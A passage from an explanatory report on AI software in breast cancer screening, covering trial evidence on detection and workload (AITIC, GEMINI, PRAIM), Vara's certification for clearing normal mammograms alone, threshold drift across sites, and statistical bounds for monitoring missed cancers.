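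The full results, from January 2026, include interval cancers (those that appeared between screenings), which earlier studies lacked. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports that these were 12% less frequent with AI support, though the trial's design could establish with confidence only that they were not meaningfully more frequent. A summary by the medical reference service epocrates gives sensitivity, now counting interval cancers, as 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity as 98.5% in both groups. This is the strongest evidence that software can direct radiologists' attention safely, but it doesn't cover examinations that nobody reads.

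AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, comes closer to that. Its researchers applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, software classified low-risk examinations as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the second strategy found about 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women.

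ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page from the software's maker, confirms that every examination in AITIC also went through standard double reading, so the software alone didn't decide any woman's result. This protected the women and let the researchers see which cancers radiologists found among the examinations that the software had cleared. The extra detection must have come from the software's help with the examinations it didn't clear, because clearing examinations can only lose cancers. A programme could use that help without automating any decisions.

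Other services use software only to check decisions not to recall. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study in which two radiologists read each examination as usual. If they decided against a recall but the software flagged the examination, two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious regions marked, and made the final decision. This kind of deferral can catch missed cancers but adds work.

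### Leaving the decision to software

In September 2026, Vara received European certification for its software to report clearly normal examinations without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist reads each of the others. Vara (2026) says this is the first breast-screening system in the world with such a certificate. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company cites PRAIM as the basis for the certification, although radiologists read every examination in PRAIM. National guidelines will determine whether screening programmes use the new mode.

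Thresholds that work on one set of records may not work in a clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service, where it found more cancers than the first reader, with 54.1% sensitivity against 43.7%. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the thresholds, so drift can evidently be a problem even without adversaries such as malware developers.

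Vara's monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection, and returns the site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. Cancer detection is harder to monitor once radiologists stop reading the examinations the software clears, because their disagreements with the software were the quickest way to find its mistakes. At the rate seen in PRAIM, a radiologist checking a random sample of cleared examinations would have to read nearly 8,000 to find one cancer.

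Showing that an error rate is very low takes even more data. *TRUST* (2026) proposes an exact binomial bound on the cancer rate among dismissed examinations, similar to the Clopper–Pearson bound for selective risk. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a programme would need about 30,000 dismissed examinations with no cancers among them. It would also have to follow those women long enough to find any cancers missed at screening.
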